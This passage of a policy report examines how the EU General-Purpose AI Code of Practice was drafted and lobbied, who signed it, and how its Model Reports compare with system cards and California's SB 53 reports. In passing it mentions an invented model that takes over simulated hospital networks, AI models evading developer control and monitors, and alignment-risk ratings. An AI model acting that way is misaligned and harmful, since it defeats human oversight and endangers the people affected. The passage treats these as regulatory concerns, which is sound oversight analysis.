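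Everyone had little time to comment, which favoured organisations with large policy teams. Participants had 27 days, including Christmas, to comment on the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* before the deadline of 15 January 2025. The third draft came out in March, about three weeks later than expected according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and comments closed after 19 days. Civil society groups had a separate workshop on 24 March, six days before that deadline. *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, thanks the chairs for the workshop and praises their openness. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, was less positive and told Corporate Europe Observatory that the organisers had said only minor changes would be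 possible.

The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, though it was due on 2 May. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a small number of leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz, a former Commission director, knows the institution well, but the article does not name the companies or give a source for the claim. If they are right, a few companies had the closest access while the drafters were removing the early assessment of each model and loosening the similarly-safe test. But in the same months, the drafters also added the five random samples and brought back six-monthly updates.

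Corporate Europe Observatory also raises concerns about the consultants who supported the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Its sources said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Accenture bought Intellera in April 2024, Wavestone received a Microsoft partner award at the end of that year, and the policy centre's corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the group that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The group does not show that the consultants slanted any summary.

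### What companies and the US government asked for

The German Bundestag's public lobbying register contains unusually specific requests. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) names Microsoft's German subsidiary as the sender of two papers on the Code. The subsidiary sent *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025, a month before the March draft appeared.

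In this paper Microsoft argued that reporting every six months was "not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers to writing redundant documents. It wanted companies to update the Model Report only after a major shift in a model's risks. It also objected to giving external evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, along with time, engineering support and computing budgets. It said the existing norm was to give selected assessors access under strict confidentiality rules. Microsoft suggested recognising other approaches, such as paying people who find flaws.

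Microsoft went further in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent to the same ministry on 8 April. It asked the drafters to make outside evaluation optional, because recital 114 of the AI Act allows either internal or external testing and there are few qualified assessors. The Code would *encourage* outside evaluation before release if three conditions were met:

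- the model poses additional risks compared with existing models
- the company lacks the expertise to assess them
- the company can find a qualified assessor.

This was weaker than the December draft, under which similar conditions had made outside assessment compulsory.

The legal argument has some force. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes that the Code is supposed to help providers meet their existing obligations without creating new ones. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation but does not explicitly require outsiders to do it. But the drafters could reasonably conclude that self-testing alone is no longer state of the art for the most dangerous models, and a company that disagrees can show compliance in another way.

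Microsoft's April paper also opposed the March draft's early report on each model, the "model-specific adequacy assessment". Microsoft said the report would likely be premature, incomplete and misleading, because training would usually not be finished. It proposed moving the useful parts into the Framework and the Model Report. It also asked, among other things, that companies not be required to report near misses or evaluate the products built on a model.

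Google asked for similar changes. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) shows that Google's German subsidiary sent the two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* to the finance ministry on 17 February. Google objected that six-monthly reports would keep essential staff from their main work, and that mandatory third-party assessments could expose intellectual property and cause bottlenecks. It also thought that the numerical indicators would create "perverse incentives" and that the Code required companies to publish too much. The register also lists a 102-page paper that Google sent to the economy ministry on 15 January, the day comments on the December draft closed, so the summary probably covers only a small part of what the company wanted.

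All these papers went to German ministries, not to the chairs. The companies had reason to lobby ministries because the member states sit on the AI Board, which had to approve the Code. They presumably made the same points to the drafters, but the papers do not prove it.

Meta took a harder line, calling the December draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, and announced in February 2025 that it would not sign. Twelve trade associations were more measured, describing the March draft as encouraging but insufficient and complaining that its reporting obligations were too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reported that some industry bodies singled out "burdensome" external risk assessments.

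The US government became involved shortly before the original deadline. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported on 30 April that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the Code. According to Bloomberg, as cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pressed the EU to pause implementation of the whole AI Act. The Trump administration had already threatened tariffs in February in response to foreign taxes or fines on large technology companies. Any such pressure would have fallen mainly on the Commission, which had to approve the Code and was already promising a lighter one. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commissioner, said at a Paris summit in February that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

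### What critics on the other side wanted

Pressure for a stricter Code began before the drafting. In July 2024, a group of members of the European Parliament asked the AI Office to involve civil society and academia as well as companies, ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) reported. The group included Brando Benifei, who had helped write the AI Act. In December, Benifei told a parliamentary committee that certain measures in the first draft needed to be "clarified and strengthened", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*.

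The strongest protests followed the March draft, and they mostly concerned the list of risks. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations told Virkkunen that the draft had downgraded fundamental rights risks, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary measures in an appendix. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that eight current and former members of Parliament also expressed "great concern" about the list.

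Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, a commentary from the Centre for European Policy, also complained that the role of outside evaluators was unclear. He warned that under the influence of large US companies, the Code might merely legitimise what they already did. But nobody in these exchanges campaigned publicly about the early assessment or the deadline for the Model Report, so companies may have met less resistance on such technical points than on fundamental rights.

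### The reporting requests and their outcomes

The table covers the requests in the three company papers that would have most affected the Model Report or the evidence behind it. All dates are in 2025.

| Request | Who made it | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen the numerical indicators | Google and Microsoft, February | The March draft removed them all | Granted |
| Publish less | Google, February | The public version shrank to a summary, required only where necessary | Granted |
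| Remove the early assessment of each model | Microsoft, April | The final text leaves it out | Granted |
| End reporting every six months | Google and Microsoft, February | The March draft did this, but the final text restored six-monthly updates for the most capable models | Granted in part |
| Drop "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators | Microsoft, February | After release, the company selects evaluators but must offer them a version with the fewest safeguards | Mostly refused |
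| Make outside evaluation before release voluntary | Microsoft, April; Google had objected to mandatory assessments in February | The final text requires it, with two exceptions | Refused |
| Leave products built on the model out of the tests | Microsoft, February and April | Tests must reflect the products that the company plans | Refused |
| Limit reporting to confirmed serious incidents | Microsoft, April | A near miss can still oblige a company to update its Model Report | Refused |

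The companies got all or part of what they wanted on four of their eight requests, and little or nothing on the rest. This count is only a rough measure of their success because the requests differ in importance. An official would probably give up the numerical indicators before giving up outside evaluation.

The drafters' refusal to follow industry was especially clear on outside evaluation. Google complained about mandatory third-party assessments in February, and in March the drafters required them by default. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) nevertheless described the March draft as narrowing third-party evaluations, with a grace period to November 2025. The exemption for sufficiently safe models may explain that description.

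### What a match can prove

A company may get what it asked for without its request having caused the outcome. The members of Parliament who asked for broad participation in July 2024 also got it, but their letter may have had no effect if the AI Office had already decided to invite everyone.

Nearly everything Microsoft and Google wanted involved removing or loosening a duty, and their influence is hard to identify because the drafters were already trying to shorten a long and repetitive text. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* describes the March draft as more streamlined than the earlier two. Some of the drafters' cuts would have matched the companies' requests even if the drafters had never heard from a company. Better evidence comes from specific proposals that few other people made, and from cases where the drafters added something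 that companies opposed.

The chairs also gave their own reasons, such as the risk that companies would game an indicator and the difficulty of removing some safeguards. These are good reasons whether or not a company suggested them. Google's complaint about perverse incentives is similar to the chairs' worry about gaming, so Google may have persuaded them, or both may have noticed the same flaw. The chairs removed more than either paper had requested, since Google wanted indicators tied to objectives and Microsoft wanted them streamlined.

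Nothing in the public record shows that industry pressure changed a reporting duty. Under pressure, the drafters would have accepted a change they thought made the Code worse, to win signatures or satisfy the Commission. They openly said that critics had persuaded them to drop one reporting duty, the November rule on sharing a company's internal report. Persuasion, unlike pressure, is not clearly objectionable, and the critics' argument was serious, whoever made it.

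Industry pressure could still have caused the changes. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU judged the Code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, which let companies dilute the text by threatening not to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters would not give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". This kind of influence can occur without a written request, because drafters can anticipate what a company will refuse.

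The Commission was open about the companies' role. It wrote in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) that each draft reflected the views of participants in the working groups and provider workshops. When the final text came out, Virkkunen described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

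Industry was also happier with the final text. In *BSA Reaction to EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Business Software Alliance welcomed changes that appeared to make it more flexible and workable. The German trade association Bitkom (2025) found it simpler and closer to the Act than the first drafts, but still wanted less bureaucracy and clearer testing duties. Google said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but remained worried about copyright and steps that slow approvals (Kroet, 2025). These reactions are consistent with industry influence, but companies could also have preferred the final text because the drafters had simply improved it.

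### Reporting compared with copyright and the list of risks

Requests on other subjects went as follows.

| Subject | Request | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Google: limit the duty to check data sets from third parties to "reasonable efforts" | The March draft required "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | Granted |
| List of risks | Google and Microsoft: make large-scale, illegal discrimination optional | The March draft did so | Granted |
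| List of risks | Microsoft: make harmful manipulation optional | It is one of the four specified risks | Refused |
| List of risks | Civil society groups: restore mandatory assessment of risks to fundamental rights | Companies must consider these risks, but they are not among the four | Granted in part |
| The AI Act | US government: pause implementation | The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025 | Refused |

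The evidence of influence is strongest for copyright, because Google's phrase "reasonable efforts" appeared in the next draft less than a month after Google sent its paper to the finance ministry. The phrase is standard legal language, so the drafters could have chosen it independently, but its appearance, together with the content of Google's request, makes coincidence less likely. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

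The evidence that industry pressure caused the change on discrimination is nearly as strong. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had asked for the change in identical words, and the drafters made it in the next version. The shared wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, but it does not show why the drafters agreed. The group's report came out before the final text, so its conclusion that companies had weakened the Code applies to the March draft.

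Among the reporting changes, only the removal of the early assessment matches a company's request about as closely. Microsoft asked the drafters to remove this document and move its useful parts elsewhere. The final text drops it and seems to keep part of it in the Model Report's six-month plans. Other readers could easily have noticed the same overlap, though, so Microsoft's request may not have caused the change. Microsoft's argument was also partly sound, because the document would have contained mostly forecasts, although an official who wanted early warning could reply that forecasts were its purpose. This looks like the most likely case of a company's request depriving the AI Office of useful information.

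Companies probably also helped to remove the indicators and reduce what they must publish, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the drafters had independent reasons to agree or the wording is less distinctive. Several other cuts do not match any specific request in the three papers. These include the standard that a report must let officials *assess* a company's methods, the explanation of each test's validity, and the reports of people who test a model after release. General complaints about burden may have encouraged the drafters to make these cuts, or the drafters may just have wanted a shorter text. The minutes of the provider workshops would be the best place to look for an answer.

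## Which companies signed, which declined, and what follows?

Most of the large American developers signed the Code. Meta refused, and no large Chinese developer has appeared on the public list of Signatories. The AI Office invited companies to sign on 17 July 2025 and planned to publish the first names on 1 August, a day before the duties began to apply.

### A list that grew and then shrank

The first list had about 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha (Kroet, 2025, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported 29 Signatories in early February 2026. The later figures come from archived copies of the European Commission's page.

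| Date | Signatories of the whole Code | Signatories of the safety chapter only |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of April 2026 | 28 | xAI |
| Copy of 1 August 2026 | 21 | xAI |
| Copy of 9 September 2026 | 21 (the same names) | xAI |

Eight names disappeared from the Commission's list of signatories between April and August: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta was added. The Commission does not explain the changes on its page, but it confirms in its questions and answers that a signatory may withdraw at any time, so the eight may have left. The Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August, which would have been an obvious time for a small firm to reconsider. The Commission may also have removed firms that turned out not to develop general-purpose models.

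The Commission's page lists only Signatories that agree to be named, so a company could have signed without appearing on it, and one that has disappeared from it might still be bound by the Code. A missing name is good evidence, but not proof, that a company hasn't signed.

The eight departures probably don't affect the Model Reports. None of those companies is known for training very large models, and every well-known developer on the April list was still listed in September.

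### Which Signatories have anything to report?

The Commission's list does not show which Signatories have a model with systemic risk, but some cases are fairly clear. In July 2025, the chairs who led the Code's drafting named one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. These three companies almost certainly owe Model Reports for their newer models.

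xAI, which develops the Grok models, probably does too. It signed the safety chapter alone, which would make little sense without a model that falls under it. Amazon and Microsoft have published safety frameworks for advanced models, which suggests that they expect to need them. Mistral AI, the best-known European developer on the list, may also have crossed the threshold. The other 15 are mostly smaller developers or firms that build AI for business customers, and probably have no such model, although IBM or Cohere could train one.

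On this count, between four and seven of the 22 listed companies have to report. The chairs assumed that the systemic-risk duties would cover 5 to 15 providers worldwide, so the Signatories may make up well under half of them.

A company without a systemic-risk model can still sign the safety chapter. The European Commission expects it to specify which models it will apply the chapter's measures to. Such a company might submit a Model Report for a fairly harmless model. The Commission does not publish these choices, so outsiders can't tell whether any company has made one.

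### xAI's partial signature

A provider may leave out a chapter, but it then loses the Code's benefits for the duties that chapter covers. xAI therefore has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules. This makes almost no difference to the Model Report. xAI has the same deadlines as OpenAI or Google and must provide the same test results, samples and reasons for accepting the risk.

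It is slightly surprising that a company would accept the longest and most technical chapter and decline the two shorter ones. But the choice fits with companies' strong resistance to the copyright rules during drafting.

### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, that it would not sign, according to *AI Act*, an account of the Code by the French law firm UGGC Avocats. Kroet reports that Meta said it refused because Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and the Code would hold back innovation. Meta had already said in February that it would not sign, so it was not reacting only to the final wording.

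Google shared part of Meta's view but signed anyway. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent company Alphabet, wrote that the Act and the Code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". The two companies therefore disagreed mainly about whether signing was worthwhile. The US government sided with Meta and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

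Meta signed a different EU code in July 2026. Reinisch (2026) explained in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Meta wants to help people recognise AI-generated content. That code covers marking and labelling such content, so signing it does not commit Meta to a Model Report, but it shows that Meta has no objection in principle to signing EU codes.

Meta's refusal to sign has become more important as its models have improved. In October 2026, Meta claimed that its new model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). The Act's test for systemic risk is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so this claim is an argument for classing Muse Wonder as a model with systemic risk if Meta offers it in the EU.

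Constantin adds that Meta has not said whether it will publish the model's parameters. That choice probably affects how Meta files in Europe less than Constantin claims. In *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) had noted about the earlier Muse Spark 1.3 that the exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models. If Muse Wonder has systemic risk, Meta has the same duties under Article 55 whether or not people can download it. Publishing the parameters would mainly change what Meta has to prove about its safeguards.

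### The missing Chinese developers

None of the three copies of the list included a large Chinese developer. This matters more now than in 2025 because European companies are using more Chinese models. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software. It attributes the wider shift to lower costs and to a scare in June 2026, when US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline around the world.

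Chinese developers also stayed out of the code on AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026. Huxiu named only one Chinese-funded signatory, Lenovo. According to Huxiu, if Chinese developers sign in order to expand in Europe, their government might restrict the export of their most advanced models' parameters, but if they don't, they face higher compliance costs in the EU and lose their say in how the rules develop. Huxiu's reasoning about the content code would also apply to the General-Purpose AI Code, probably more strongly, because a Model Report contains far more sensitive information than a promise to label images.

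Huxiu also wrongly claims that Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters must meet all the systemic-risk duties. The Act's threshold is based on training computation, so some Chinese models with far more than 70 billion parameters may fall outside the class unless the Commission designates them.

### What a signature buys

The main benefit of signing is a route to compliance that the regulator has accepted in advance. On 1 August 2025 the Commission published its opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In assessing the safety chapter, the Commission pointed to the requirements that evaluations be reproducible and inform the decision on whether a risk is acceptable, according to the database Digital Policy Alert. The Commission left the AI Board to make its own assessment,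 and noted that the Code will be monitored and may change.

The opinion is about the text of the Code and does not establish that any particular Signatory follows it or that its tests are good enough. The Act reserves the presumption of compliance for harmonised standards, although UGGC Avocats writes that Signatories should benefit from one. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a bridge until those standards exist, so signing will probably matter less once they do.

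Signatories get several other advantages:

- The Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission added this promise in the final version of its guidelines.
- They can expect fewer requests for information, and fewer requests for access so that officials can test their models.
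- The AI Office will not necessarily treat a Signatory as having broken its commitments if it hasn't implemented all of them immediately after signing.
- They may pay smaller fines.

Bertuzzi reported an expectation that signatories would face smaller fines. This has some basis in Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, which requires the Commission to take commitments made in codes of practice into account when it sets a fine. The Act does not specify a discount. The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of EUR 50 billion, the maximum would be EUR 1.5 billion, and even a modest reduction would be worth far more than the cost of writing Model Reports.

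Signatories are free to withdraw from the Code, and they aren't automatically bound by later versions. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite Signatories to sign any update. A company could decline a stricter version, though it would then presumably have to prove its compliance in another way.

### What refusal costs

A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties as one that does. It must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they ensure compliance. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code.

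Suppose the company in the invented hospital case had refused to sign. Part of its gap analysis might look like this:

| What the Code requires | What the company does instead | What the company has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators test the model before release | It pays anyone who finds a flaw after release | Why it is good enough to find dangerous abilities once customers already have the model |
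| At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | It keeps its logs but sends no samples | How officials can check that the scores mean what the company claims |
| Updates every six months for the most capable models | It reassesses only after a major change | How it would notice a series of small gains |

Paying for reports of flaws is one of the alternatives that Microsoft suggested to the German government during the drafting, so the example is plausible. The company in the example could defend some of these choices, for instance by pointing out that Article 55 doesn't explicitly require outside testers. But it would be arguing against a text that the Commission has already approved, and officials would ask why it does less than its competitors. A company that refuses the Code as too burdensome may therefore still have to explain, measure by measure, why it doesn't follow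 it.

Companies outside the Code may also face closer supervision. The Commission warns that they may get more requests for information, including about modifications, and for access to their models throughout the models' lives, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

### A seat on the Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can also influence how the AI Office interprets the Code. On 2 February 2026 the Office set up the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, to help Signatories apply the Code consistently. Most Signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce*. Members discuss new research and how to put the commitments into practice, and may comment on guidance before the Office issues it. The Office can also consult outsiders. It has published the members' names and the rules of procedure in a document called the Vademecum.

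The Taskforce is required to meet only once a year, but it held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, less than six months after it began. CADE reported that members discussed the clauses on competitors' models and how information about real-world use could support risk assessments after release. The discussion of real-world use could affect the Model Report, because evidence of unexpected use can oblige a company to update it.

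The Taskforce only advises, and its input does not replace the Office's public consultations. But the chapter leaves many questions open, such as how quickly a company must finish an update after a jailbreak, or whether a similarly safe model can serve as a reference for the next one. Taskforce members will probably be among the first to hear how the Office is inclined to answer, and have a chance to influence its decision. Meta and the Chinese developers don't have that chance, even though the Office may compare their measures with the Code as the members have helped to interpret it.

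There is also a risk because the companies with the most to gain from a lenient reading meet regularly with the regulator, while independent evaluators and civil society groups take part only when the Office invites them or opens a consultation. Publishing detailed minutes would help, especially after the complaints about missing minutes from the drafting workshops.

### Does refusal leave the AI Office knowing less?

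A Signatory has to send the AI Office its Model Report around the time of release, without waiting for a request. A company outside the Code initially gives the Office a notification that the model exists and an account of the company's measures. The Commission has set no comparable deadline or list of contents for that account.

A gap analysis does not solve this problem, because it covers methods and not findings. The hospital company could complete the whole table above, honestly and in detail, without mentioning that its model took over 14 of 100 simulated hospital networks. Officials would have to ask for that figure, which they have the power to do, but the answer might arrive well after the model is on sale.

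If the Office used its powers fully, it might also learn more about Meta's models from its own tests and detailed questions than it learns about a Signatory's from a thin Model Report. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission sent requests about safety and security to more than 30 companies in late August, including Chinese ones. Since only 22 companies were on the public list, at least nine of the recipients were not. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is not publicly known whether Meta was among them. It is also not known whether Meta has submitted a gap analysis, or whether the Commission has accepted any company's alternative to the safety chapter.

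The Office could remove most of the disadvantage with a standard request. Whenever a company that hasn't signed the Code notifies it of a new model, the Office could ask the company to provide, by the release date, the information listed in Measures 7.1 to 7.5. The company could still argue that it owes less than a Signatory, but it would have to do so item by item and before release.

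## How do the reports compare with system cards and California's transparency reports?

Most large developers publish documents about their models that the AI Office can read, whether or not they have signed the Code. The closest to a Model Report is the system card, which a developer normally publishes when it releases a model. California has also required a "transparency report" from developers of the largest models since SB 53 came into force, on 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert. A system card can also serve as the transparency report.

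### Who can read them

The Model Report has the smallest audience. The AI Office receives it without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to the company require them. Measure 7.7 doesn't limit this exception to European laws, so an American company that used classified material to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons could probably redact the results. The Measure also doesn't require the company to mark or explain what it removed, so an official who noticed a gap would have to ask about it.

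Companies can't redact their reports to protect trade secrets. According to the recitals in the European Commission's text of the chapter, the AI Office handles the information it receives in accordance with Article 78 of the AI Act, which covers confidentiality. Commercial confidentiality remains protected as far as EU law requires. This lets a company tell officials things it would never publish, such as how it protects its model's parameters. But it also means few people can check the report. Outside evaluators can't see how the company described their findings unless the company shows them, and researchers can't point out that a benchmark is out of date.

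A company can give up this protection by publishing the whole report. Measure 7.7 lets it submit the report through a publicly accessible link.

Under Measure 10.2, a Signatory has to publish only summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, and of updates to them, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level. It may leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to cover the company's test methods, its outside evaluators or its reasons for accepting the risk, and the Measure sets no publication date. A Signatory doesn't have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe under the Code.

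The argument for publishing is stronger than the argument against it. Other parts of the chapter expect Signatories to take account of incidents and near misses involving similar models, including those of other developers, which is hard if those developers publish nothing. In the invented hospital case, hospitals could also prepare better if they knew that a model on sale had taken over 14 of 100 simulated networks. Under the recitals, Signatories accept that the Measures should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which favours a broader reading of when publication is necessary. A company could still argue that it almost never is, because the AI Office already has the full report and can act on it.

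System cards are public, but the Code does not govern their contents. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many people call them "model cards", an older term that strictly covers only the model, not the product around it. Each developer decides what to include, so the cards vary greatly in length. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, found OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading the "giant doorstops" Anthropic publishes.

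### What California requires

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained or started to train a "frontier model", which is a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could have to submit a Model Report in the EU and nothing in California.

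A company must publish the transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving it to an outside evaluator mainly for testing doesn't count as deploying.

Every frontier developer must state:

- its website, and a way for people to contact it
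- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output that the model supports
- the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

None of this concerns safety tests. A "large frontier developer", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year together with its affiliates, must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model, which it carries out under its own published safety framework
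- the results of those assessments
- how far third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its framework.

A startup with a dangerous model could therefore publish a California transparency report without test results. Under the Code, it could shorten its Model Report but would still have to include the results.

The statute's definition of "catastrophic risk" narrows the report further. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following:

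- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyber-attack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

Harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, is not on this list. The cyber-attacks in the hospital case would probably not qualify either. The company expects each attack to cause EUR 10 million to 50 million in damage, far below $1 billion, so an attack would count only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. Criminal groups also direct the model in the company's scenario, so the attacks arguably have human oversight. The company could reasonably conclude that this scenario poses no catastrophic risk, and its transparency report might not mention the 14 networks.

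California lets a company redact what it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. California allows far more redaction than the Code does, but has stricter rules for explaining it.

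**Penalties.** Only California's Attorney General can seek a penalty, which depends on the seriousness of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. Only large developers face these penalties, so a smaller developer that published nothing would break the law without being penalized under it. For a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, far below the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover. But a large developer clearly breaks California's law if it publishes no transparency report, while sending no Model Report breaches only a Signatory's voluntary commitment.

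The summaries in California's transparency reports can be very short. The statute prescribes no test, format or level of detail, although the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings. A company could probably comply by naming the risks it assessed, reporting that the model was below the company's thresholds and adding that one outside firm tested the model for a week.

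However, the law prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company published the thin entry for the invented virology test while knowing that the model had scored far higher in other configurations, the Attorney General would have a good argument that the entry was misleading. A large developer can also face a penalty for not following its own safety framework.

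California goes further than the Code on models used only inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. In the hospital case, if the company had assessed the risk of its staff's use of the model from November 2026, it should have sent California a quarterly summary by early February, about a month before the first Model Report was due.

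### The three documents side by side

| | Model Report | System card | California transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Commitment by companies that sign the Code | None of its own, but can serve as a transparency report | State law, with penalties for large developers |
| Trigger | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market | The developer's choice, usually a release | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model |
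| Evaluation methods | How the company ran, scored and elicited each relevant test | The developer's choice | No specific requirement |
| Results | All relevant results | The developer's choice | Summary for catastrophic risks, from large developers |
| Raw samples | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation, and more on request | Sometimes selected excerpts | None |
| External evaluators | Their available reports, their access, and reasons for choosing them or having none | Often a summary of their findings | How far they took part, from large developers |
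| Justification | Detailed, with a safety margin and the conditions that would overturn it | Varies, often a conclusion about the level of risk | No specific requirement |
| Updates | After a material change, and every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Optional | A new report for each substantially modified version |
| Audience | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The public | The public |

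The Model Report looks better than the other two documents in almost every row of the table, but outsiders can verify only the other two, which are public. Someone who has tested the model can rebut a false claim in a system card within hours, while only the officials who read a Model Report can catch a false claim there.

California also gives companies more control over when they must publish a new transparency report than the table shows. Each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require one. The hospital company might decide that letting its model run programs unattended for days is not a substantial modification because it did not retrain the model. Under the Code, it would still have to update its Model Report.

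The difference in updates matters when one document relies on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This resembles the Code's test for a similarly safe model, though the Code requires a separate comparison for each risk.

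By September, Anthropic had raised its alignment risk rating from very low to low in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, saying that recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A Signatory whose earlier Model Report relied on the lower rating would have to check whether its justification still held. Neither SB 53 nor any rule about system cards clearly requires a company to revise an old card for this reason.

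### One system card against Measure 7.3

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026 with a model it calls the most capable it has broadly deployed. The marks below show how the card's overview, its alignment and monitoring sections, and its main tests of biological knowledge compare with Measure 7.3. The biology tests can be compared directly with the invented virology test. The card covers its cyber tests and detailed safeguards separately.

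| Item of Measure 7.3 | Mark | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) How the company identified the risks | In part | Three categories of severe harm from OpenAI's own framework, which do not include manipulation |
| 1(b) Uncertainty about how people will use the model | In part | A simulated release to OpenAI's own staff, with a warning that outside use may differ |
| 1(c) Results of risk modelling | In part | The steps where novices and experts would most need help, but no full pathway to harm |
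| 1(d) Risk estimates | In part | A capability level ("High"), not a probability and severity of harm |
| 1(e) Conduct, tasks and scoring | Meets | The number and type of questions, the scoring rule and the treatment of refusals |
| 1(e) Elicitation | In part | A general statement that covers all the capability tests |
| 1(e) Comparisons | Meets | Expert scores for the biology tests, and earlier OpenAI models |
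| 1(f) Samples | In part | Selected excerpts from monitoring tests, but no random samples from the biology tests |
| 1(g) Access and resources | In part | A note that UK AISI had limited time, without the number of days |
| 1(h) Similarly safe model | Not applicable | Astra is more capable than OpenAI's earlier models |
| 2 Safety mitigations and their limits | At least in part | Monitoring and refusal training, with frank results on how the model can evade monitors |
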